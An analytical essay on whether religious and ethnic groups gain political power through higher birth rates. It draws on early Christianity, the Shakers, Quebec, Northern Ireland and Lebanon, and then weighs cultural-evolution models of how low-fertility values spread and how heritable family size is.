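Surveys of religion and family size rarely cover more than the past century, and most come from countries at peace. Older and more violent rivalries give a better idea of whether births can change who holds power. In several of them, conversion, migration or decisions about whom to count changed the population figures at least as much as births did.

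### Early Christianity

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that this growth would produce 6 million Christians by 300, about a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, without any mass conversions. In *Stark statistics and early church*, Guffey (2009) extends the projection to nearly 9 million in 312, when the emperor Constantine converted, and 31.7 million by 350, more than half of the empire's estimated 60 million people.

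Births can't account for most of this growth. A population growing by 3.4% a year multiplies by about 2.3 every 25 years. Women in the ancient world probably needed about five births each to keep the population steady, because so many people died young. Christian women would have needed eleven or twelve to produce this growth through births alone. If each generation of Christians had raised 20% more children to adulthood than it needed to replace itself, a large advantage at the time, births would have supplied about 0.7 percentage points of the 3.4%. The rest would have required fewer than three converts a year for every 100 Christians, who could plausibly have found them among their friends and relatives.

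Stark thought Christians had an advantage in births. Roman parents could legally abandon unwanted newborns, and Stark believed they abandoned girls more often than boys. Christians condemned both abandonment and abortion. In Stark's account, the church therefore had more women and more births, and some of its women married pagans who later converted. Stark also argued that Christians' response to epidemics helped them survive at higher rates, according to Psephizo's *What will revival look like?*.

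Historians have found Stark's arithmetic more useful than these explanations. In *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow?*, Ehrman writes that specialists faulted Stark for using ancient sources uncritically. A sermon against abandoning infants is good evidence that a bishop disapproved of the practice, but weak evidence of how often pagans did it or whether ordinary Christians obeyed. No birth records survive that could settle the question.

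The growth curve is also less certain than its precise totals suggest, because its starting and ending figures are both rough guesses. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, Ehrman calculates that if Christianity began with 20 believers instead of 1,000, it would have had to grow by 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. Births would then account for an even smaller share of the growth.

Since Christians already made up about 15% of the empire in 312, Stark concluded that "Constantine was not responsible for the triumph of Christianity." Stark's model can't establish this, because it uses the same growth rate before and after 312 and so assumes that the emperor's support made no difference. A 15% share didn't give Christians control of anything, though it may have made Christianity more attractive to an emperor looking for allies. The church gained state support because Constantine,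 who commanded an army, converted.

### The Shakers

The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, were celibate and so depended entirely on recruitment. They lived in communal villages where men and women shared the leadership. They accepted adult converts and raised orphans, but most of the orphans left when they grew up. The sect had roughly 4,000 members in the middle of the century and fewer than 1,000 by 1900. One community survives, in Maine, with a handful of members.

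The Shakers had no births, so their retained growth factor was zero. If members stayed for 40 years on average, a village had to replace 2.5% of them every year to avoid shrinking. Early Christians whose families only just replaced themselves would have needed about 3.4 converts a year per 100 members to match Stark's growth curve. The same recruitment rate would have increased the Shakers' numbers by only 0.9% a year. Christians could stop winning converts for a generation and keep their numbers as long as their children stayed in the church, whereas the Shakers had no children to replace members when recruitment slowed.

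### Quebec and the "revenge of the cradle"

After Britain conquered New France in 1760, very few immigrants came from France, but French Canadians continued to have large families. Levine and Savoie's *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery Inside an Enigma* cites an average of 7.2 children per married couple between 1630 and 1875. Quebec's population grew thirteen-fold from 1761 to 1851, according to eCampusOntario's *Historical Demography of Canada, 1608-1921*. That is about 2.9% a year, nearly as fast as the Amish today, although British and Irish immigrants contributed to the growth.

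In 1918, the Jesuit priest Louis Lalande popularised the phrase *la revanche des berceaux*, the revenge of the cradle. The idea was that French Canadians could win back through births what they had lost in war. In Canada as a whole, though, births did little more than maintain the French share of the population. People of French origin made up about 31% of Canadians in the 1871 census and 30% in the 1961 census. Most immigrants joined the English-speaking population, and about one in ten French Canadians moved to the United States between 1840 and 1940.

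Researchers disagree about whether leaders persuaded French Canadians to have large families. In the Population Reference Bureau's *Quebec's Alternative to Pronatalism* (2001), the sociologist Catherine Krull says that politicians and clergy successfully promoted high fertility. Gérard Bouchard and Richard Lalou, whose work Levine and Savoie discuss, doubt that nationalism explains the high fertility, since many European countries had birth rates as high as Quebec's or higher. The timing supports Bouchard and Lalou. French Canadians had large families for more than a century before the British conquest that those families were supposed to avenge, and average family size had been falling for decades by the time Lalande wrote.

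In the early twentieth century, a quarter of Quebec families had nine or more children, and these families produced half of all births. If all their children had gone on to have equally large families, and everyone else had continued as before, such families would have risen to half of the total in one generation and three-quarters in two. Instead, they disappeared very quickly in the middle of the century because the children chose not to have as many children as their parents had. Most of those children still spoke French and called themselves Catholic, so Quebec's Catholics had passed on their language and religious identity much more reliably than their family size.

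Quebec's total fertility rate fell from nearly four children per woman in 1961 to about two in 1971. In the same decade, known as the Quiet Revolution, the provincial government took over schools, hospitals and welfare from the church. Krull and Trovato's *Where have all the children gone?* connects the fall in fertility to the province's modernization.

Loss of faith can't fully explain Quebec's fall in fertility, because much of the decline in churchgoing came later. The Christian Century reports that 48% of Quebecers still went to church at least monthly in 1986. By 2011, monthly attendance had fallen to 17%. The total fertility rate was already down to 1.49 in 1988, so many Catholics must have given up large families while they were still going to church.

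In 1988, Quebec began paying parents for having children. The payment for a third or later child eventually reached C$8,000, and the total fertility rate rose to 1.72 by 1990. The number of births then fell again, and families with three or more children remained uncommon. Statistics Canada has since found higher fertility in Quebec than in neighbouring Ontario, but few Quebecers were going to church by then, so the clergy's influence is unlikely to explain the difference.

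French speakers in Quebec gained the most power after they had lost their advantage in births. They had long been a large majority in the province, but English speakers dominated business there. From the 1960s, provincial governments used their control of education and language policy to change this, and a 1977 law required most immigrants' children to attend school in French. Quebec had begun to use non-parental transmission, in this case schooling, to make up for fewer births. French speakers were only 30% of Canada's population, but they could do this because the federal system gave them a province to govern.

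### Northern Ireland

When Britain divided Ireland in 1921, about a third of Northern Ireland's people were Catholic. Most Catholics wanted a united Ireland, while most Protestants wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. Both sides had reason to watch birth rates, because a Catholic majority might one day vote to leave.

Catholics in Northern Ireland had larger families than Protestants but emigrated at a much higher rate, so their share of the population rose only from 33.5% in the 1926 census to 34.9% in 1961. It then grew faster. Figures in *Religion and Fertility in Contemporary Northern Ireland* (McGregor and McKee, 2016) imply that about 44% of people in 2001 had a Catholic background and 53% a Protestant one.

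McGregor and McKee linked census returns to birth registrations for more than 108,000 women and followed them from 1997 to 2007. Among women who had reached 40, the gap in family size was narrowing, entirely because Catholics were having fewer children.

| Year of birth | Catholic: children by age 40 | Protestant: children by age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1962 | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| 1963–1967 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
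| 1968–1972 | 2.35 | 2.03 |

In an average year, 6.4% of the Catholic women in the study and 5.7% of the Protestant women gave birth, a difference of about 12%. But the Catholics were younger on average and lived in poorer areas. When McGregor and McKee compared women of similar age, neighbourhood and number of existing children, being Catholic raised the chance of giving birth by only about 4%. This may understate the effect of religion over a lifetime, since religion may also have influenced how many children a woman already had. Still, Catholics differed more from women who had left Catholicism than from Protestants.

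The Catholic Church had ample opportunity to promote its teaching on contraception, since 97% of Catholic primary pupils attended Catholic-managed schools in 2010–11. McGregor and McKee conclude that the church could communicate its views but not make people follow them. They suggest that part of the remaining fertility gap comes from segregation, because Catholics and Protestants who live and study apart have less influence on one another's family lives.

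Northern Ireland's 2021 census was the first to find more people with a Catholic background (45.7%) than a Protestant one (43.5%). Neither group was a majority, and the number of people outside both was growing. The share of people with no religion rose from about 10% in 2001 to 17% in 2021, although McGregor and McKee had expected higher religious birth rates to put secularism under pressure. In the Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey, the share of people who called themselves neither unionist nor nationalist also rose, from a third in 1998 to half in 2018, but it has since fallen.

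Catholics in Northern Ireland gained a share of power before they outnumbered Protestants. For Northern Ireland's first fifty years, unionists controlled the government through majority rule, and Catholics faced discrimination in housing, jobs and local representation. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which followed three decades of violence, required unionists and nationalists to govern together and gave Catholics' representatives a veto over major decisions.

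The nationalist party Sinn Féin won the most seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly for the first time in 2022, with 29% of the vote, helped by a split in the unionist vote between several parties. This gave it the post of first minister, but the deputy first minister, a unionist, has equal powers. By contrast, the Good Friday Agreement allows a simple majority to decide Irish unity in a referendum. People who identify as neither unionist nor nationalist would probably determine the result.

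### Lebanon

Lebanon ties political office to religion much more directly. Its present borders date from 1920, when France, which controlled the territory after the First World War, added mostly Muslim areas to the mountain province of Mount Lebanon. In *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, Jaulin (2009) explains that Christians made up at least two-thirds of the old province but only about half of the new country. The advantage in births that Lebanese Muslims had in 1971 would have taken about 46 years to produce a change of that size.

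The next dispute was about whether to count emigrants. Many people, most of them Christians, had left Mount Lebanon for the Americas after its silk industry declined. The balance between the religions in the 1932 census depended heavily on whether officials included the emigrants.

| People counted in 1932 | Christians | Muslims, including Druze |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Residents and emigrants who left after 30 August 1924 | 52.5% | 46.3% |
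| Residents and all recorded emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% |

Among residents, Christians exceeded half by only about 250 people. The government used a count close to the middle row, which excluded most people who had emigrated before Lebanese nationality existed. In 1943, the head of state, Ayoub Tabet, counted many of these emigrants and gave Christians 32 seats in parliament and Muslims 22. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the elections. Edward Spears, the British representative, then proposed six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones until a new census could be held.

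Lebanon has refused to repeat its national census. An unwritten agreement, the National Pact, gave the presidency to Maronites (the largest Christian group), the premiership to Sunni Muslims and the post of speaker of parliament to Shia Muslims. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* attributes the refusal to fear that new results would strain this arrangement.

Fertility differed widely between Lebanon's religious groups by the early 1970s. A 1970 survey cited by Country Studies found an average of 5.0 children in Shia families, 4.4 in Sunni families and 3.6 in non-Maronite Christian families. MercatorNet's *The myth of disappearing Lebanese Christians* reports estimates from the Lebanese Information Centre, a Beirut think tank, of 5.44 children per Muslim woman and 3.56 per Christian woman in 1971, and 1.82 and 1.53 in 2004. Much of the gap seems to have come from timing. *Christian-Muslim fertility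 differences in poor settings in Greater Beirut, Lebanon* (Kaddour, 2009) found that in three poor communities, Christian fertility started falling at least ten years before Muslim fertility.

Monthly Magazine's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives figures showing that Christians fell from 59% of registered Lebanese in 1932 to 35% in 2006. This exaggerates the decline because the 1932 figure includes all emigrants, many of whom never obtained Lebanese nationality. If the 1932 share is taken as 52.5% instead, the ratio of Muslims to Christians rose by about 1.0% a year. Assuming that a generation is 28 years, the 1971 gap in births would by itself have raised the ratio by about 1.5% a year, and the smaller 2004 gap by about 0.6%, so births probably account for most of the change.

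Other causes were smaller or partly cancelled out. A 1994 decree gave citizenship to a group that was 79% Muslim but lowered the Christian share by less than one percentage point. During the civil war of 1975–1990, 80% of emigrants in the first decade were Christian, according to the Lebanese Information Centre, while 83% of those who left afterwards were Muslim.

The division of power changed only through that war, which also involved Palestinian armed groups, Israel and Syria. The Taif Agreement of 1989 replaced the 6:5 ratio of Christian to Muslim seats with equal numbers and gave some of the president's powers to the prime minister and cabinet. Christians were probably already well under half of the population, so the new quota still protected them.

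Quotas also don't determine who controls the seats. Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who points out that under electoral districts drawn in the 1990s, Muslim voters chose most of the Christian members of parliament. Of the large communities, Shia Muslims grew fastest, by 946% since 1932 according to Annahar (2019), but their quota did not grow to match. Their influence grew largely through Hezbollah, a party with its own militia. After a political crisis in 2008, another agreement gave more power to the communities Hezbollah represents.

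The approximate sizes of Lebanon's religious groups are well known, so secrecy can't be the main thing keeping the system in place. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* cites 2016 voter lists in which 29% of voters were Shia, 28% Sunni and 21% Maronite. But without an official count, nobody has to act on these figures.

The status of emigrants is also still disputed. In November 2025, the government proposed letting them vote for all 128 seats in parliament instead of for six separate seats divided by religion, as International IDEA reports in *November 2025* (2025). The following March, parliament postponed the 2026 election to 2028 because of the conflict between Israel and Hezbollah, according to International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026).

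### Do groups use births as a weapon?

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft calls the use of fertility as a political weapon against rival ethnic or religious groups "wombfare". In *Wombfare* (2021), she argues that both religious and secular groups do this to gain influence, and that the resulting differences in population growth can lead to civil war or state collapse. Her cases are Lebanon, Israel and Palestine, fundamentalist Christians in the West, and Mormons in the United States.

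Lebanon supports part of this argument. Large differences in population growth made a fixed division of power harder to defend, and people fought over that division. But such differences can cause conflict even if no one planned them, and the evidence that Lebanese families had children for political reasons is weak. Muslim fertility fell by two-thirds between 1971 and 2004, even though the country spent fifteen of those years in a civil war in which both sides cared intensely about their relative numbers. Fertility among Arab women in Israel also fell sharply while the conflict there continued.

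Northern Ireland provides slight evidence of demographic competition. McGregor and McKee estimated that a Protestant woman's odds of giving birth in a given year were about 9% lower in an entirely Protestant area than in one with almost no other Protestants. This is what one would expect if outnumbered Protestants were trying to catch up. But Catholics showed no such pattern, and the neighbourhoods could have differed in ways the study didn't measure. Birth rates in both communities also rose and fell together with the economy.

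Parents have little reason to respond to a leader's appeal for births. They pay for the child, but one more voter will almost never change the outcome of an election, and any political benefit goes to the whole group about eighteen years later, when the child can vote.

The benefit to the group also depends on the political system. Under majority rule, growing from 49% to 51% of the population can bring control of the government, while growing from 20% to 35% may bring very little. In Lebanon since 1989, a community has not automatically gained seats when its share of the population grew. If people had children mainly for political advantage, they should have more where a majority is within reach. Northern Ireland's Catholics were approaching that point in the late twentieth century, but their families were getting smaller.

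Appeals to have more children may have more effect where a community rewards parents directly, as the Amish and the Litvak Haredim do with social standing. Quebec's cash payments also had some effect, at least briefly. None of this is evidence that parents were trying to outnumber another group.

### Real gaps and political alarm

Political alarm about births can rest on accurate figures. After Northern Ireland's 1981 census, the demographer Paul Compton examined the claim that higher Catholic fertility would inevitably end the Protestant majority. That majority has since disappeared. The people who raised the alarm were less reliable about the political consequences, because they counted everyone with a Catholic background as a future vote for a united Ireland.

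Some critics accused supporters of Quebec's 1988 payments to parents of newborns of inventing a fertility crisis to advance nationalism. Fertility was indeed low, at 1.49 children per woman. But it is disputable whether Quebec needed more births to preserve its culture, since it could also teach French to newcomers.

Lebanon shows how easily people can use population forecasts to support a political argument. The Lebanese Information Centre predicted that Christians would rise from 34% of the population to more than 39% by 2045. The study's lead author, Wissam Raji, said this ruled out a proposal to divide power equally between Christians, Sunnis and Shia, which would have reduced the Christians' share of power from half to a third.

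By the centre's own figures, births and emigration should both have lowered the Christian share. Muslims were still having more children than Christians. The centre cited the fact that Muslims made up about 60% of emigrants since 1992 as a reason for Christian recovery, but Muslims were about two-thirds of the population, so Christians were still emigrating at a higher rate.

Monthly Magazine forecast the opposite trend, with Christians falling to 27% of registered Lebanese by 2081. It extended growth rates from only four years over three-quarters of a century. A similar projection made in 1971 would have missed the fall in Muslim fertility from more than five children per woman to fewer than two.

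## How low-fertility secular and liberal values spread

In Quebec, Lebanon and Northern Ireland, large families became rarer because people who had grown up in them chose small ones. A value that lowers fertility can spread this way as long as people adopt it faster than its holders' lower birth rate reduces their share of the population.

### Conversion against births

Suppose some people in a population hold a value that leads to large families and the rest hold one that leads to small families. Births and deaths alone would make the small-family group grow at g per year and the large-family group at g + s, where s is the selection strength. People also convert through contact. Let b be the yearly rate at which large-family people would convert if everyone they met came from the small-family group. If small-family people are a fraction x of the population, the actual rate is bx.

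Those conversions add b(1 − x) to the small-family group's growth rate, so the two groups grow at these rates:

- large families: g + s − bx
- small families: g + b(1 − x)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the yearly change in the odds of the small-family value:

change in odds = b − s

The fraction x cancels out, so the small-family value spreads if b is greater than s and shrinks if b is less than s, whether its holders are 1% or 90% of the population. If people convert in both directions, b is the difference between the two rates.

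Worldwide, Christian women average 2.7 children and women with no religion average 1.7. With 28-year generations, this gives the small-family value a reproductive disadvantage, s, of about 1.65% a year. While the value is rare, every 100 holders must win about 1.65 converts a year to keep their share of the population. Once nearly everyone holds it, about 37% of large-family people convert in each generation at the same conversion rate, b.

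| Conversion rate (b), per year | Yearly change in odds | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.65% | never |
| 2% | +0.35% | about 1,300 |
| 3% | +1.35% | 341 |
| 5% | +3.35% | 137 |
| 10% | +8.35% | 55 |

We can estimate b from the earlier comparisons of births with actual religious change. To produce the observed decline in religion despite the birth gap, b would have to be about 2.7% a year worldwide, 3.5% in Finland and 5.7% in the United States. These figures are only approximate because they count everything except births as conversion, including migration and differences in age.

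For the small-family value to spread in the model, some people must also hold it at the start. Colleran recommends separating the origin of low fertility from its spread and its persistence, because each may have different causes. Most of the theories below are about spread, and they differ in what makes b positive.

### Copying people of high status

Boyd and Richerson proposed that people imitate those who have done well. Professional careers take years of education, so people who put off marriage and children have an advantage in competing for these jobs. Far fewer adults can become managers or professors than can become parents, but those who do influence many more people than a parent does. A teacher recommends education to hundreds of pupils and is also an example of someone who chose it.

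If people copied everyone equally, conversions in the two directions would cancel out and b would be zero. If people copy high-status people slightly more than others, and high-status people have smaller families, b is positive.

The economist Robin Hanson quotes some of the evidence in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, on Overcoming Bias. In one experiment, people gave their views on student activism after hearing from an expert on either activism or the Ming dynasty. They moved towards the expert's opinion equally often in both cases. People may therefore copy successful people even in matters unrelated to that success. But the experiment tested stated opinions, which are very different from decisions about how many children to have.

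The theory also depends on high-status people having small families. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, note that before birth rates fell, richer people tended to have more children. Copying them at that time would have spread large families. Competition for professional jobs could explain why the pattern reversed, but Colleran points out that most models simply assume the reversal.

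Field studies give the theory mixed support. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, report that there is still no direct causal evidence that people adopt small families by copying prestigious people. Where birth rates have only begun to fall, modern contraception has spread slowly, which suggests little such copying. In rural Poland, where the decline is further along, women's communities and social networks predicted their fertility and contraceptive use better than their individual circumstances did. Copying could explain this pattern, but so could the schools, employers and prices that neighbours share.

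It is also unclear whom people copy. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) distinguishes copying successful people from copying people whom many others have already copied. If people copy those who are already widely copied, a small-family lifestyle could keep spreading after it stops bringing success.

### Fewer relatives to talk to

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes a different cause. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children, so they may encourage childbearing slightly more than friends or colleagues do. As people move away for education and work, they spend less time with relatives and hear less of this encouragement. In the paper's model, even a small difference between what relatives and others say builds up over generations into a large change in norms.

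To look for that difference, Newson and colleagues randomly assigned 379 women from rich countries to read one of 16 scenarios. In each, a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara is sometimes Nicola's mother and sometimes her friend. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

When Nicola was well placed to raise a child, participants who had played her mother had about twice the odds of favouring pregnancy as those who had played her friend, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When Nicola's husband was dying, they had only about a quarter of the friends' odds. Mothers may thus care more about whether a daughter can raise a child successfully, which is not the same as wanting her to have more children. The theory is about what people tell one another, but the role made no significant difference to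 the replies participants wrote. Social norms had a much larger effect. The odds of a "yes" for a single woman planning to raise a child alone were about a tenth of those for the woman about to be widowed.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is no stronger. Alvergne and Stevens found little sign that relatives discourage contraception. In a Tanzanian study, women with maternal relatives around them were more likely to use it. Thai women with extended family ties were also more likely to use it, while in the Gambia the presence of relatives made no difference. These studies aren't a decisive test, because many African women use contraception to space births and may still have large families.

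Newson and Richerson (2009), in *Why Do People Become Modern*, extend the theory from family size to modern values in general. They want to explain why values keep changing rapidly in countries that industrialised generations ago. A gradual build-up of small biases could explain this, but there is still little evidence for the biases.

### Fewer deaths

Birth rates usually fall after death rates do. In the simple model, a fall in mortality has no effect on which value wins, because it raises both groups' growth rates equally and leaves s unchanged. Wodarz and colleagues show that it does have an effect in a crowded population, where births can only fill the places that deaths leave open.

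Suppose small-family people would have 20% fewer births than large-family people if there were room for everyone. In a full population where 5% of people die each year, the large-family group gains about 1% a year on a small minority with small families. If only 0.5% die each year, it gains about 0.1% a year. Conversion to small-family values doesn't depend on deaths in the same way, so a conversion rate that is too low to offset the large-family group's gain at the higher death rate can be enough at the lower one.

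Let R and r be the birth rates of the large-family and small-family groups when there is room, and β the net conversion rate. The small-family value takes over completely if the death rate is below the lower of these limits, and disappears if it is above the upper one:

- lower limit: r / [1 + (R − r)/β]
- upper limit: R / [1 + (R − r)/β]

Both values persist when the death rate is between the two limits. With R at 8%, r at 6.4% and β at 1% per time step, the limits are about 2.5% and 3.1%. Wodarz and colleagues used these rates in a simulation where people keep founding new settlements. The small-family value won when the death rate was 0.5% and lost when it was 5%, so the result can hold in a growing population too.

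However, mortality matters in these models only if small-family people have more social influence and crowding limits growth in each settlement. Wodarz and colleagues also simulated a historical fall in mortality, and the average birth rate halved in two or three generations. This result is weak evidence of how fast real birth rates should fall, because they chose the numbers, including a conversion rate 25 times the higher birth rate, to produce roughly that pace.

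### Education that opens the way for other norms

One value can also help another spread, a process researchers call cultural niche construction. In a 2004 model, Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that as education becomes more common, people learn more from teachers and other adults and less from their parents. People with few children have more time to become teachers or take other influential roles. Even if they are only slightly overrepresented in those roles, small families can spread, as long as education greatly increases learning from people other than parents.

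Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, extend this to learning from peers. Their model has two values, a preference for long schooling and acceptance of contraception. Couples in which both partners accept contraception have a fraction f fewer children than couples in which both reject it. A person who meets someone who accepts contraception comes to accept it too with probability h. Universal education multiplies this probability by 1 + γ. The parameter ψ measures conformity, from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum).

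If children are equally likely to take after either parent and everyone favours long schooling, acceptance can spread from a tiny minority when

f < 2 × [1 − 1/(1 + h(1 − ψ)(1 + γ))]

If nobody favours long schooling, γ has no effect. The table gives the largest reduction in family size at which contraception can still spread when h = 0.2 and γ = 2.

| | Nobody favours long schooling | Everyone does |
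|---|---|---|
| No conformity | 33% | 75% |
| Moderate conformity (ψ = 0.5) | 18% | 46% |

Going from 2.7 children to 1.7 is a reduction of 37%. With these numbers, contraception that had this effect could spread only with education, but then it could spread even among moderately conformist people. At maximum conformity it could never start spreading. But conformity helps an idea once more than half of people accept it, which may be why birth rates sometimes resist change for a long time and then fall suddenly.

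Colleran describes a related model by Borenstein and colleagues, in which norms spread between communities. People in a community with little schooling can adopt the norm of having small families from better-educated neighbours. This could explain why birth rates have fallen at lower and lower levels of development, especially among neighbours who share a language or religion.

Education is associated with low fertility. Denton and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis in which women's years of schooling were more strongly linked to fertility than income per person, contraceptive use or family-planning programmes were. But this doesn't show that education works by spreading norms, because school also takes up years in which women might otherwise have children and raises the wages they give up by staying at home. In Ethiopia, education and the number of children a woman already had predicted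 contraceptive use better than her social contacts did. *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* points out that education may be a way of learning from others, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Telling the causes apart

The theories are hard to test against one another because they often predict the same behaviour. Someone who has two children after watching successful neighbours do so may be copying them, or may have learned from them what raising a child costs. Colleran also considers whether parents with small families eventually leave more descendants because their children are better educated. If so, small families could spread without any conversion, but no study has found that they do.

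Data on whole populations are more useful for ruling out explanations of how people learn than for choosing between them. Kandler and colleagues found this by simulating populations in which they knew how people learned, then checking whether they could infer this from the resulting data. Records of change over time were more informative than data from a single point in time.

By that standard, Quebec's rapid fall in fertility is strong evidence that children learn what size of family to have from people other than their parents, or decide for themselves. The evidence for any particular reason why they do so is much weaker. The rising cost of raising children could also produce rapid change, as could economic security in the case of liberal values, and these causes may well work together with imitation.

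### Why isolation protects large families

Whatever the reason for conversion, a group with large families can reduce it by limiting contact with outsiders. If the group's women average six children and everyone else averages 1.7, selection strength is about 4.5% a year. If its members mixed freely and converted at the 5.7% estimated for the United States, the group would shrink relative to everyone else despite its higher birth rate. Halving outside contacts would cut the conversion rate, b, to about 2.9%, and the group would instead grow by about 1.7% a year relative to everyone else.

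The Amish lose about 15% of each generation, which corresponds to a conversion rate of 0.6% a year, about a tenth of the American estimate. Isolation probably explains much of the difference, although shunning and the difficulty of starting over outside the community also discourage people from leaving.

Amish customs weaken several of the proposed causes of conversion. Young people gain status through baptism, marriage and children, so the successful people around them have large families. Relatives live nearby, children leave school at 14, and their teachers are unlikely to encourage professional careers. Richerson and Boyd describe the Amish and Hutterites as exceptions that prove their rule, because these groups have prospered while continuing to have large families. Colleran adds that such groups adopt useful economic innovations from outside, while their norms prevent changes in family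 life.

The Hutterites are a less convincing exception now, because their families have become much smaller even though they still live in separate colonies. Isolation seems to keep children in a group more reliably than it keeps them committed to large families.

### When the recruits run out

If low-fertility values spread by converting other people's children, they may depend on other groups continuing to have children. Hanson complains that Richerson and Boyd show little interest in where falling fertility leads or in what the Anabaptist exceptions mean for the future.

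If everyone converted to a low-fertility value, it would run out of recruits but keep its share, because no rival value would be left to replace it. The population would still shrink, by about 0.75% a year at 1.7 children per woman. Wodarz and colleagues found an extreme case in a model where family size could keep changing. When death rates were low enough, people copied smaller and smaller families until the population died out.

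The objection is much stronger if some people are harder to convert than others. Suppose that 1% of a population has small families, 94% has large families and is open to conversion at 5% a year, and 5% has large families and never converts. Women in the large-family groups average 2.7 children, and those in the small-family group average 1.7. The small-family share rises to a peak of 75% after roughly 230 years, when few people open to conversion remain. The group that never converts grows throughout, and about a century after the peak the small-family share has fallen to half.

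One reply is that closed groups become open over time. The closed group in this example would stop gaining if 37% of its members in each generation became as open as everyone else. Arab women in Israel, Muslims in Lebanon and the Hutterites all had large families in the mid-twentieth century, but family size has since fallen by half or more in all three groups.

Colleran explains that in a model by Kolk and colleagues, low fertility persists if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing and children can develop preferences that differ from their parents'. People who resisted one reason for having few children may find another more attractive. The next section covers whether this is enough to stop birth rates from rising again.

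This reply is less persuasive for groups with very large families. If women average six children, about 72% of each generation would have to leave or have families as small as those outside the group to cancel its advantage. Groups can also learn to resist outside values, as the Haredim did for a time after they began closing themselves off in the 1970s.

Another reply is that secular and liberal values need not lower fertility. If people who hold a value have as many children as everyone else, s is zero and any net conversion is enough for the value to spread. In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) found that Americans with more children, and the children themselves, are more conservative about abortion and same-sex marriage. But they found that the link with family size is specific to questions about the traditional family, and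 they attribute much of it to religion and education. Vogl told PsyPost, in *New research suggests large families have made socially conservative views more prevalent*, that family size has no robust link with party.

*Political Attitude and Fertility* uses the same long-running American survey and finds that people who call themselves more conservative have more children, even after allowing for religious attendance. The results are compatible if many people call themselves conservative because of their views on family life. In that case, people with liberal views on taxes or foreign policy may have as many children as those with conservative views on these issues, or nearly as many.

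Even egalitarian views about women's roles face only a small reproductive disadvantage within most countries. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, used surveys that asked about women's right to jobs, university education and political leadership. In the average country, women with less egalitarian views had 0.17 more children and had their first about a year and a half earlier. If women average 2.2 children, this disadvantage (s) is only about 0.3% a year, which a modest rate of conversion to egalitarian views can easily outweigh.

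The differences between countries are much larger, and people have less contact across borders. From 1995 to 2022, support for gender equality in the average country rose from 52 to 62.5 on a 100-point scale. Among all the world's adults, it rose only from 53 to 55. Akaliyski and colleagues calculate that it would have reached 57 if every country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults. Faster population growth in less egalitarian countries therefore explains about a quarter of the difference between the two trends. Most of the rest arose because opinion in some very populous parts of the world changed little or became less egalitarian.

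A liberal society whose women averaged about 2.1 children could maintain its population without recruits. Few now come close. Women in Northern Europe, which is known for policies that support parents, average 1.5 children, only slightly more than the 1.3 in Southern Europe.

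## Whether inherited family size will raise birth rates again

Birth rates may eventually rise again even if nobody is persuaded to have more children. People who want few children leave few descendants, so each generation contains a larger share of people whose parents wanted many. If children tend to have families about as large as the ones they grew up in, average family size should increase.

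The geneticist Ronald Fisher made this argument in 1930, after finding that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. Collins and Page (2019) used it to forecast world population in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. They cite Danish data showing that, among people born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. The cohort was only in its mid-twenties by then, so some of those from large families may just have started having children earlier.

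### How closely family sizes match

Researchers usually ask people aged 40 or over how many siblings and how many children they have, then calculate the correlation between the two numbers. A correlation of 0 would mean that someone's number of siblings doesn't help predict their number of children, while 1 would allow a perfect prediction.

Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, measured the correlation between people's number of siblings and their number of children in 28 countries. The median correlation was 0.14, and most were between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.14 means that the number of siblings accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how many children people have. In the largest set of surveys, people with no siblings had 1.50 children on average, and people with five or more had 2.23. Each extra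 sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or about 3% after Murphy controlled for education.

The link between parents' and children's family sizes is fairly new in most places. Among English families from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, the correlation was only 0.02. It strengthened as birth rates fell, perhaps because birth control let people act on their own preferences. The Hutterites don't fit this explanation, since their correlations were between 0.2 and 0.3 even though they did not limit births. Murphy found that the link is no longer getting stronger.

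### Genes or upbringing

These correlations can't show why family sizes match, because most parents give their children both their genes and their upbringing. They often pass on their religion and level of education too, and both affect family size.

Researchers compare twins to estimate the heritability of family size, the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins have more similar family sizes, genes probably contribute. Collins and Page report that modern estimates mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. But heritability can change quickly. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline.

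Other researchers have studied families that had an extra child by chance. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* describes a Swedish study in which people who gained an extra sibling because their mother had twins did not have more children themselves. In a Norwegian study, an extra sibling raised men's fertility but lowered women's. Growing up in a larger family therefore doesn't seem to be the reason people from larger families have more children. More likely, parents and children share something that affects both generations, such as genes or religion.

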